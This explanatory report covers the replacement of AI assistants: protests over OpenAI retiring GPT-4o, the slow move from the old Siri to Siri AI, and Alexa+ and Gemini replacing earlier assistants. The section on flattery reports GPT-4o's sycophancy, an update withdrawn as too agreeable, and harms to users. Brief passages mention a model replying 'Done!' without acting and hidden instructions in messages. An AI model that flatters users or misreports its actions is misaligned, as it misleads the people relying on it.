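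Lai argues that being forced to switch turned private grief into a campaign about rights. Of the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. But that is a small sample, and Lai calls the pattern suggestive. Wu's percentages are provisional too. So far, one person has checked GPT-4o mini's sorting of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, and nobody has done the same for the demands.

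### Which complaints a better model can answer

A more capable successor has the best chance of winning over users who prefer the old model out of working habit. If it does the same job better, they will eventually relearn their prompts, but they need time. When OpenAI explained why it had brought GPT-4o back, it said some Plus and Pro users needed longer to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas. OpenAI promises businesses that use its API at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, although it gave only three months for the last copies of GPT-4o.

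Companionship is harder. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Those options may satisfy people who missed the tone, but they don't help someone who believes that Rui existed only in GPT-4o and would see even a perfect copy as an imitation. Few protesters were looking for a substitute. Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them.

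Even a model that was better at everything would not have answered the complaint about choice, because OpenAI would still have taken away the option to refuse it. The remedies are policies such as longer notice or continued access to old models. One campaigner, BlueBeba, proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the parameters of retired models but keep the training data and methods secret, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). BlueBeba compared this to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe. The proposal would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model, but the company couldn't recall the parameters once people had downloaded them. That is a serious objection because GPT-4o features in lawsuits over users' deaths.

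### Whether the newer models lost empathy

Many protesters called the newer models cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same 14 emotional conversations, from a panic attack to a teenager looking for an AI friend. A clinical psychologist had written the user's messages in advance. They ran each ten-turn conversation five times per model, which produced 2,100 responses, and an automated system scored each response from 1 to 10.

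| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The other two changes probably aren't, and they go in opposite directions. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. When the user was having panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

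This is decent evidence that GPT-5-mini can reply as sympathetically as GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is a small relative of the model that replaced GPT-4o for most people. The scoring system is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10 on empathy, which left little room for a difference to show. Each conversation also started with no history, whereas the protesters were comparing a new model with one they had talked to for months.

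GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-5-mini, so Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed its occasional brilliant replies. But the difference in consistency on empathy was small, and there was no comparable campaign for o4-mini, which was less consistent than either. Their explanation that few consumers talked to o4-mini is plausible but leaves the theory untested.

### The case that users preferred flattery

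A less charitable explanation for GPT-4o's popularity is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them too much. Part of GPT-4o's training used people's ratings of its answers, and if people rate agreement highly, a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant, and may rate that answer higher than a warning that they might struggle to pay rent.

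OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too agreeable. Before the release, expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt slightly off". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well. That makes it hard to treat users' approval of GPT-4o in August as proof of its quality.

Critics also blame the model for harming users. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired the model because it couldn't reduce these dangers enough. OpenAI's own announcement mentions only low usage and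 improvements in the newer models. The 300 cases are less telling because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for fifteen months, so a large share of all chatbot conversations in that period, including harmful ones, must have involved it.

One of Keeman and Keeman's results doesn't fit the sycophancy explanation very well. When a user tried to get unsafe medical advice through guilt and emotional pressure, GPT-4o scored 7.6 for avoiding such advice, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5-mini and 5.8 for o4-mini. A model that simply gave people what they wanted should have done worse. But this was a single scenario, and the researchers used the API with their own short instructions, so GPT-4o may have behaved differently in ChatGPT.

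The protesters' best reply is that GPT-5 did worse at their own tasks. Users in Lai's sample called its writing less creative and less nuanced, and found it unreliable for complex professional work. A Reddit commenter quoted by Willison said the change hurt their work in "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations. In Wu's sample, 28% of the posts that gave a reason said no available alternative was adequate. OpenAI partly conceded this when it said it had strengthened support for creative work in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

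Sycophancy could explain some of these reports. A novelist whose assistant praises every chapter may well think the chapters are better. It doesn't explain others well, such as the "diminished contextual awareness" that users described in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, because flattery has nothing to do with whether a model has forgotten a character's name. A blind test could settle much of this, but none of the four studies ran one. Writers would work with both models without knowing which was which, and other readers would judge the results.

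Until someone does, the protest is good evidence that many people enjoyed GPT-4o more, but weak evidence that it served them better. It also doesn't show that the benchmarks were wrong, because the benchmarks hardly test conversation. Many protesters accepted that GPT-5 was more capable, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

### GPT-4o and the four tests

GPT-4o clearly failed the first test. GPT-5 scored about 21 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and cost the same, since free users got it on the free plan. The gain was probably smaller for people who got GPT-5's quick answers without reasoning, and there may have been no gain in creative conversation.

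GPT-4o also failed the second, because OpenAI withdrew it twice. It was in service for 21 months, which is shorter than the low end of "a few years".

Subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, but nearly all were using something else by January 2026, so among them it also failed the test of whether users kept using it. Defaults strongly influence what people use, though, and many subscribers may never have opened the model menu. OpenAI moved free users off GPT-4o in August 2025, when it was still their default, so there is no way to tell how many would have stayed.

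GPT-4o passed only the incompatibility test. It and its successors ran in data centers, so nobody needed a new phone or computer to switch.

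## Siri, 2011 to 2026: fifteen years to a replacement

Apple took nearly fifteen years to replace Siri, the voice assistant it launched on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, while OpenAI now replaces free ChatGPT's default model about every ten weeks. Siri gained languages, voices and features in that time, but it still matched each request to one of a limited number of commands. On September 14, 2026, Apple released Siri AI, a new version built on language models, as part of iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system, but many iPhone owners still can't use it.

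### Four steps from speech to action

The older Siri first turned a spoken request into text. It then sorted the text into a broad subject, or domain, such as weather or music, and picked out details such as a name or a time. It passed the result to code that carried out the action, usually in an app. Researchers call the user's specific goal the "intent" and the details "slots", according to *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022).

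Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, describe how Apple built these steps. Siri had more than 60 domains at the time. "Call Chris" belonged to Phone, for example, and "What time does Starbucks close" to LocalBusiness. An invented request, "Remind me to call Anna at six", would go through the steps like this:

| Step | Result |
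|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The text "remind me to call Anna at six" |
| Choice of domain | Reminders |
| Details | Task: "call Anna". Time: "six" |
| Action | The Reminders app saves "Call Anna" for 6 p.m. |

Choosing the domain is harder than it looks, because "call Anna" is a perfectly good Phone command. Apple gave the job to seven small neural networks. Each one assigned a probability to every domain, and Siri combined them with a geometric mean:

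combined score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇)^(1/7)

Suppose six networks give Reminders 90% and the seventh, misled by the word "call", gives it 10%. The combined score is 66%, whereas an ordinary average would be 79%, so one very low score has a large effect. Reminders would still win here, because the other six gave Phone very low scores.

A second program labeled every word to pick out the details. In the usual scheme, "call" begins the task, "Anna" continues it, "six" begins the time, and the remaining words belong to neither.

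### Why better language models elsewhere didn't help

Siri would fail at "Remind me to call Anna when her flight lands" even if it transcribed every word correctly and chose the right domain. A reminder could hold a task and a time or place, but not the arrival of a flight whose number was in an email. At best, the user would get a reminder that read "call Anna when her flight lands" and never went off.

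Even a perfect classifier could not have fixed this, because it would still have had to pick from the same 60 or so domains, and the code behind each domain could do only what Apple's engineers had written it to do. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could respond to almost any text, but Siri's pipeline had no step that could use such a response. Apple could have used a language model to choose domains more accurately, but this would only have reduced misunderstandings, without giving Siri any new abilities.

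Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost* quotes the newspaper's description of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems" that understood a finite list of requests. Requests outside Siri's list were common. Chen and colleagues give the example "Book me a hotel this weekend on the planet Mars". When Apple's staff used a standard method to find difficult requests worth labeling, they had to go through 18,700 to get 10,000 that Siri could handle even in principle. The classifier had no label for the rest, so a separate component had to catch them.

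Adding to the list was slow. Apple trained the domain classifier on about 870,000 examples, and people had to label new ones by hand. Swapping in 20,000 better-chosen examples cut the error rate by about 9% (4.5% according to the paper's conclusion), so if Siri had been misfiling ten requests in a hundred, it would still have misfiled at least nine.

New commands also interfered with old ones. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) explains that assistants of this kind used one shared scheme of domains and intents, so adding to it could mean redrawing domain boundaries and relabeling data. A request such as "How can I bake an apple pie?" might belong to several domains. Firstpost reported that John Burkey, an engineer Apple assigned to improve Siri in 2014, remembered that adding a few phrases could mean rebuilding the whole database,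 which took up to six weeks. A more complex feature could take nearly a year. Burkey was describing a much earlier Siri, and Apple may well have sped up the process later, but Chen and colleagues still complained in 2019 that labeling was slow and expensive.

By March 2025, Apple had given the older Siri access to a better model through ChatGPT, so Siri could pass on questions it couldn't answer. This helped with questions about the world, but not with Anna's flight, because ChatGPT could neither search the user's email nor set the reminder.

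### Twenty-seven months from promise to release

Apple announced a more personal Siri on June 10, 2024, at WWDC, its annual developer conference. MacRumors' *Apple Confirms Google Gemini Will Power Next-Generation Siri This Year* describes a demonstration similar to the flight example, in which an iPhone user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation and Siri found the answers in Mail and Messages.

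| Date | What Apple said about the new Siri | When people could expect it |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2024 | It would arrive in the coming months | December 2024 or spring 2025, by Apple's internal plan |
| March 2025 | It would take "longer than we thought" | "In the coming year", which Apple later said meant 2026 |
| June 2025 | It needed more time | 2026, with no exact date |
| January 12, 2026 | Google's Gemini models would help power it | "This year"; the press expected March or April |
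| June 8, 2026 | Apple showed it again, as Siri AI | "Later this year", as a beta |
| September 14, 2026 | Apple released it in English | |

TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* is the source for the wording of the first promise, and Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) printed the March statement in full. The joint statement Google (2026) published in January did not give a month.

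Siri AI came out 27 months after the announcement and 21 months after Apple's first internal target. It was also about five months later than the spring 2026 release MacRumors had expected, but Apple's own promise in 2025 was only for some time in 2026, and it kept that promise. During those 27 months, OpenAI replaced free ChatGPT's default model six times.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay on stage in June 2025, saying "This work needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He later said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that Apple had been working on two designs, V1 and V2. V1 was working by the 2024 conference, and Apple was confident enough to announce it. Apple then spent months improving how V1 searched and acted inside apps, but it still wasn't reliable enough, so Apple dropped it in spring 2025 and moved to V2.

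This is believable, since a system that works in a demonstration can easily fail too often for everyday use, but it probably isn't the whole story. Seven months later, Apple said that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for its models, which suggests that Apple's own models were part of the problem. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

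Apple also changed its mind about what people wanted. In the 2025 interview, Federighi and the marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said that Apple aimed to put AI inside existing features, and Tom's Guide summed up their message as Apple not wanting to build a chatbot. A year later, Siri AI came with its own app, where users can scroll back through past conversations, much as they can in ChatGPT.

### What Google contributed and where the models run

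Siri AI isn't Gemini under another name. Apple describes five models that it "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | More expressive voices and better dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most work that is too heavy for the device |
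| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning and using tools |

Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says Apple used Gemini models to train its own, which sounds like distillation. Apple also trained the models on TPUs, chips that Google designs, and runs the most capable one in Google's cloud. Apple's private cloud had previously run only on Apple chips in Apple's data centers (9to5Mac, 2026).

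AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which would take up about 11 GB at 4.5 bits each. No current iPhone could spare that much working memory, so Apple keeps the full model in the phone's storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit a request. Many models of this type select new parameters for every token, but a phone's storage is too slow for that. Apple's model selects them once when it reads the request, then only occasionally while it writes the answer.

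The biggest change from the older Siri is that a request no longer has to fit a fixed list of domains to reach an app. A component Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the models to an index of the user's messages, emails and photos, and to a "toolbox" of actions that apps offer. Siri AI can also use what is on the screen and search the web. For "Remind me to call Anna when her flight lands", it could in principle find the flight in an email, look up the arrival time online and set the reminder in the Reminders app.

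The index and the toolbox stay on the device. Apple (2026) says that when a request needs a server, the server doesn't store the user's personal data or make it available to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this. It also says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or their conversations with Siri.

Apple also published results from tests run before the release. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%. The gain was smaller on the device, where they preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. These are large improvements for one year, but the published comparisons are only with Apple's earlier models, not with ChatGPT or Google's own Gemini.

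### Who still has the older Siri

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and newer, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards, as Apple's release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* confirm. Someone with an iPhone 14 can therefore install the new operating system and find the old assistant in it. The likely reason is memory, since the iPhone 15 has 6 GB and the 15 Pro has 8 GB.

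The cut-off also affects people with newer phones. Apple was still selling the standard iPhone 15 in the summer of 2025, a year after it first announced the new Siri. The iPhone 11, released in 2019, received a new version of iOS seven years later. If Apple supports the iPhone 15 for as long, it will still be updating phones that run the older Siri in the autumn of 2030.

Siri AI is delayed in the European Union, even for people with a recent phone. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, a law that obliges the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says regulators read the law as requiring it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launches. Apple proposed a go-between called Trusted System Agent, which it would introduce over 18 months while Siri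 AI was already available. It says the European Commission refused this and every other proposal.

The security worry is reasonable, because an assistant that can read messages and make purchases is a good target for someone who hides instructions in a message. But Apple also has a commercial reason to resist. The same access would let ChatGPT or Gemini do on an iPhone what only Siri AI can do now, and Apple's 18-month plan would have given Siri a long head start. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to pressure the Commission.

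EU users can already have Siri AI on a Mac, so the technology itself is ready. For iPhones and iPads, Gurman's best case in early October was a wait of about five more months, until March 2027. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) points out that Apple has held back AI features there before, but this time it gave no timeline.

Siri AI isn't available on any device in China. Apple said in June that it was still working through regulatory requirements. The headlines Apple lists up to mid-November include no launch in China or on European iPhones, so both exclusions very likely still applied in early December 2026.

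The delay for other languages was shorter. Siri AI started in English, and Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple announced more languages on October 26. A French speaker in Montreal can use Siri AI on an iPhone, but one in Paris has to use a Mac.

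### From SiriKit to App Intents

Siri AI can act only in apps whose developers have made that possible. From 2016, developers connected their apps to Siri with SiriKit, a set of programming tools that supported a fixed list of request types, such as sending a message, making a payment or booking a ride. The developer of an app for identifying birds had no way to connect it, because none of the request types fitted.

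With App Intents, which Apple introduced in 2022, the developer instead describes each action the app can perform and the details it needs. A grocery app might offer "add to basket", with an item and a quantity. The older Siri could run such actions, but it relied mostly on phrases the developer had supplied. A language model can match the description to whatever words the user chooses, so "we're out of milk again" could be enough to add milk to the basket.

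For Siri to find things inside an app, the developer also has to add the app's content to Spotlight, the device's search index. This integration takes work, and it was a weak point in Apple's first attempt, V1. Federighi said the company spent months trying to make V1 work across more app intents before abandoning it.

Apple's June announcement gives developers no deadline. Popular apps could probably offer their main actions within a year or two, because their developers release updates often and don't want Siri to work only with a competitor's app. Other apps will take longer. Many apps have users on phones with the older Siri as well as phones with the new one, so their developers have a reason to keep older Siri features working until about 2030. The EU dispute slows adoption further, because Apple says developers there can't test or use the new Siri features for their iPhone and iPad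 apps.

The older Siri couldn't do anything in most apps either, so an incomplete Siri AI is still an improvement. But users will find it hard to guess which requests will work. Someone who asks Siri to move a dentist appointment and finds that it can't may not try again after the clinic's app adds the feature.

### Better than the old Siri, behind ChatGPT

Even before its release, reviewers who compared Siri AI with its predecessor mostly liked it. In *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, Wirth (2026) thought Siri was finally catching up. After using a test version for a month, Christoffel (2026) was more enthusiastic in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Smith (2026) called it "practical but plain" in *iOS 27 preview*.

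After the release, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the new Siri. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports the results. If the "100+" in the headline counts only requests that worked, at least 80% did. That is a good result for an assistant with Siri's reputation, but one person chose the requests, and nobody tried the same list on the older Siri or ChatGPT.

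Federico Viticci, who edits MacStories, a site about Apple products, and does much of his work with AI agents, wrote the most useful review for comparing Siri AI with ChatGPT. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the models "subpar compared to the competition" and far behind the frontier on benchmarks. He couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question of fact. He also called it "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the phone, can draw on the user's personal information and can act inside the apps people already have.

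So Siri AI was already behind ChatGPT as a general assistant when it launched. It probably trailed Gemini too, though the evidence is less direct. Apple's models learned partly from Gemini and are probably weaker, and Google can put its newest models straight into its own assistant.

People who want to find a hotel confirmation or send a set of photos may not care about ChatGPT's higher scores if it can't reach their email or photos. Viticci had already predicted in July, in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026), that Siri AI would probably be a massive success and a serious threat to OpenAI. It is too early to tell whether the prediction is right, but Apple doesn't need the best model for it to come true, only one that is good enough for requests that depend on access to the phone.

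The older Siri now looks obsolete to people who have Siri AI. Many of them had thought so since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost four years before Apple released the replacement. iPhone 14 owners still have the older Siri, which fails the incompatibility test on their phones because no update will make Siri AI run there.

The next replacement should take less time because Apple no longer has to rebuild the whole assistant. It can put a new model on its servers without requiring anyone to buy a new phone. But Apple has released a new generation of models each year since 2024, and at that rate Siri's models could be a year old before they are replaced. OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users to GPT-6 Luna 24 days after Siri AI came out.

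Apple also has to pay for the servers, so some Siri AI features have usage limits. Siri had always come free with the phone, but 9to5Mac reports that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's monthly paid storage service, now include more use of these features.

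## Alexa and Google Assistant: new software on speakers already sold

Apple's new Siri needs a fairly recent iPhone, but Amazon and Google are putting their new assistants on speakers that people bought up to ten years ago, so owners don't have to buy new hardware. But the update may make a speaker better at discussing the news while making it worse at controlling the lights, which is what some owners bought it for.

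### Speakers that stay on the shelf

Amazon counts more than 600 million Alexa devices. This is the best public guide to how many people already own and use, although it seems to include Fire TV products as well as speakers, and some of the devices may be unplugged.

Most people ask these devices for simple things. In Japan, according to Amazon (2026), customers used Alexa for over 2.6 billion smart-home actions in a year and asked it over 410 million questions, or about six actions for every question. Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) explains that this is a problem for Amazon because people who set timers and check the weather don't bring in any money.

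It is harder to say how long people keep a speaker. A speaker has few parts that wear out, and it does the same job in its eighth year as in its first. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) mentions still using a JBL Link View, a smart display from 2018. The table shows how much it matters how long people keep their speakers, assuming steady sales and the same lifespan for every speaker.

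| Years people keep a speaker | Today's speakers still in use in December 2028 | In December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

If people keep speakers for eight years and a new assistant required new hardware, half of today's speakers would still have the old assistant at the end of 2030. A software update can reach nearly all of them much sooner, because the language models run in data centers and the speaker mainly has to record a request and play the reply. A speaker's memory therefore matters far less than a phone's does for Siri AI.

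Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa and Echo at Amazon, said in January 2026 that 97% of the devices the company had ever shipped could run the new Alexa, Stuff reports. The exceptions include the first two generations of the Echo. Three percent of 600 million is 18 million devices, but fewer are probably still in use, because the oldest models are the most likely to have broken or been recycled.

### From a demonstration in 2023 to Japan in 2026

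Amazon first showed an Alexa built on a language model in September 2023. A year later, according to a Reuters report that Mobile World Live summarized, Amazon planned to release a version in October 2024 that used Anthropic's Claude, because Amazon's own software took six or seven seconds to respond. That release didn't happen, and Amazon (2025) announced the finished product, Alexa+, on February 26, 2025.

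| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Early Access begins for a limited number of US customers |
| November 20, 2025 | Early Access in Canada |
| February 4, 2026 | Release to everyone in the US |
| March 19, 2026 | Early Access in the UK |
| May 7, 2026 | Early Access in Germany and Austria |
| June 11, 2026 | Full release in Canada |
| October 29, 2026 | Early Access in Japan |
| 2027 | More than ten further countries, according to Amazon's plan |

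TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) reports the full US release, which came about 28 months after the first demonstration, a month longer than Apple took with Siri AI. At the end of October 2026, Alexa+ was still in Early Access in eleven of its thirteen countries. People there could get it by buying a new Echo, or by registering one they already had and waiting for an invitation.

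Alexa+ costs nothing extra for members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery and streaming program. Other Americans pay $19.99 a month, more than for Prime itself, which started at $15 a month in 2025. They can use Alexa+ for free by text on a website or in an app, but not on a speaker. So whether an American's old Echo gets the new assistant depends more on Prime membership than on the age of the device. Stuff reports that Amazon upgraded Prime members without asking them, though they could switch back.

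### Amazon's own numbers

All the figures for how many people use Alexa+, and how much, come from Amazon. Amazon (2026) said in February that tens of millions had joined Early Access and that they interacted with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old version. In January, it had reported three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. In *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Rausch says that people who moved to Alexa+ listened to 25% more music, which surprised the company.

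By October, Amazon (2026) was claiming that "hundreds of millions" of customers used "the new Alexa experiences" and talked to Alexa two to three times more. It didn't define "experiences", which could include Alexa for Shopping, an assistant for people browsing its store. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 400 million customers used that product in twelve months. Some of them may never have owned a speaker. If the October figure includes them, the number of people who talk to Alexa+ at home could be far below "hundreds of millions".

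The engagement figures probably reflect a real increase, but they may overstate it. People who asked for early access were keener than average. Anyone who switched back to the old Alexa may have dropped out of the later figures, which would raise the average for those who stayed. Repeated attempts to turn on the same lamp may also count as separate interactions. Amazon's February and October announcements don't include the share of people who switched back, which would help settle this.

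### Turning off the kitchen light

When Amazon launched Alexa+, it wrote that one technical problem was that language models don't inherently support APIs, the interfaces through which one program gives instructions to another. Another was that the models often give different answers to the same question, which may be fine in a chat but not when "controlling devices in your home". Amazon also had to balance accuracy against speed.

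The request "turn off the kitchen light" shows where each difficulty arises. The older Alexa sorted requests into commands much as the older Siri did. The right-hand column shows, in simplified form, what a language model has to do.

| Step | Older design | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the request | Software turns the sound into text | The same |
| Decide what kind of request it is | A classifier picks "smart home" | A router picks a model, which reads the text along with its instructions and the list of devices |
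| Choose the action | "Turn off" leads to one fixed command | The model chooses among many possible software calls |
| Choose the device | A program looks up "kitchen light" in a list of names | The model fills in the device and the setting |
| Act | The command goes to the lamp | Software checks the call and sends it to the lamp |
| Reply | A chime or "OK" | The model may write a sentence |

The call might look like this:

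set_power(device = "kitchen light", state = "off")

The model writes the call token by token, as it does any other text, and any part of it can be wrong. It might pick the wrong light, or the call that controls the heating. It could also reply "Done!" without writing a call. The older design makes mistakes too, but when it can't match a request to a command, it usually says so and does nothing.

Writing the call also takes time. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 25-token call takes a quarter of a second, which few people would mind. If it first reasons for 300 tokens, the light stays on for another three seconds, long enough for the person to walk to the switch.

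The last problem is that the same command can lead to different calls. An assistant often picks partly at random among the likely next tokens, which makes conversation less repetitive. Engineers can turn this off for commands so that the model always takes the most likely token. But the model's input also includes the recent conversation and the state of the home, which may differ from one evening to the next.

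If a model gets 98% of household commands right, a family that gives 20 commands a day would see a mistake every two and a half days. At 99.9%, it would see one every fifty days. Even the best models score noticeably lower on easy questions when they have to be right every time, which is what families expect of a light switch. Across Japan's 2.6 billion smart-home actions, a 2% failure rate would mean 52 million failures a year.

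Amazon says Alexa+ is flexible enough to dim the lights when someone complains that it's too bright, or change the temperature when someone is cold. The older Alexa needed something closer to a direct order.

### Fixed commands make a comeback

Amazon's answer is to use many models instead of one big one. Rausch says that Alexa uses over 70 models, each chosen for particular tasks, and calls the result a "non-deterministic system", meaning that the same request won't always produce the same response. The old Alexa, by contrast, had a database of jokes written by comedy writers. *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant* describes another part of the design, bundles of software and instructions that Amazon calls "experts". Each handles one kind of task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step itself.

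Accounts differ on which models handle which Alexa requests. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami shortly after the 2025 launch, unnamed sources said that Claude handled requests needing more "intellectual heft" and Amazon's own models handled the easier ones. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* quotes Amazon's reply that its Nova model had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex ones. Both accounts could be largely true, since most requests to a speaker are easy.

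Amazon has since moved further towards cheap and predictable answers. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarizes internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026 that Business Insider obtained. They describe sending more requests to Amazon's own models instead of Claude, reusing stored results, and giving more deterministic responses, so that fewer requests need a model to generate a new answer. Amazon aimed to cut costs, but the same changes should also make Alexa+ faster and more consistent for lights and timers.

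The savings may mean worse answers to harder requests. The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) reports that Amazon is sending more traffic to models weaker than Anthropic's. In the article, Peter Gostev of Arena AI warns that a model with a low price per token can end up expensive if it needs several attempts. As with free ChatGPT, the cost of each answer gives companies a reason to use cheaper models, so speakers may lag behind the best available models even when their software is new.

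### One bad week in Germany

The harshest review comes from Martin Thalberg, a longtime Alexa user with several Echo devices. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) describes Thalberg's week with Alexa+ in Early Access, obtained by buying a new device. Lights seemed to take forever to respond. Alexa+ mixed up rooms and groups of devices, or no longer recognized them. When Thalberg named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. Thalberg accepted that Alexa+ was better at open questions, but preferred the old Alexa, which simply said when it couldn't help, and switched back.

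The design may explain the heating mistake. Software that can infer a change of temperature from "I'm cold" has to consider the heating as a possible meaning of many sentences, and a number such as 20 could be a brightness or a temperature. But this is a guess about one incident, and the fault could equally have been in how Alexa+ imported the names of the household's devices.

Consumer Reports came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same feature, calling Alexa+ "a big step forward", especially for controlling a smart home, with an occasional weird glitch. Its reviewer mostly used a first-generation Echo Show 15, so a favorable experience didn't require the newest hardware. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, found Alexa+ far better at conversation than the old Alexa but not ahead of ChatGPT's voice mode. Futurum Group's *Amazon’s Alexa+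 Challenges GPT and Gemini with Voice-First Design* mentions uneven results on older devices and users' reports of replies that took 10 to 15 seconds.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Thalberg used the German version six months after it arrived, while the American reviewers used the English version, which Amazon developed first. Homes also differ. An assistant can interpret commands much more easily in a flat with four lamps than in a house where "kitchen" is the name of a room, a speaker and a group of lights.

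A handful of reviews can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. If one of three reviewers switches back, the true share among all households could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, even if the reviewers were a random sample. They aren't, and people are more likely to write about a terrible week than an uneventful one.

A useful test would give both versions of Alexa the same commands in the same house and record how long each command took and whether it worked. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from 99.5% would take roughly 850 commands for each version, or six weeks of a family's normal use. Thalberg's week was long enough to reveal serious problems, but a week without any would have been weak evidence that Alexa+ was as dependable as its predecessor. It is fair to say that Alexa+ is better at conversation, but it will remain unclear whether it is better or worse at controlling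 lights until someone publishes such a test.

### Google sets a date

Amazon lets people go back to the old Alexa, but Google is withdrawing its old assistant altogether. In March 2025, Google said Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones by the end of the year, and in December it postponed the change into 2026. *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google emailed users in August 2026 to say removal would start on September 4 and take a few weeks. Google roughly kept to that date. The change was spreading widely by September 28, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026), and Simons could no longer find the option to switch back on any of three phones.

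Speakers are taking longer. Google began offering Gemini for Home, the speaker version, in autumn 2025, but only to people who opted in. Schenck's *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (November 20, 2026) reports that Google will retire Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027. The original Google Home speaker went on sale in November 2016, so Assistant will have run on speakers for almost eleven years. mobiFlip's *Google Assistant wird im Sommer 2027 (fast) komplett eingestellt* (2026) notes that the whole switch has taken longer than Google planned.

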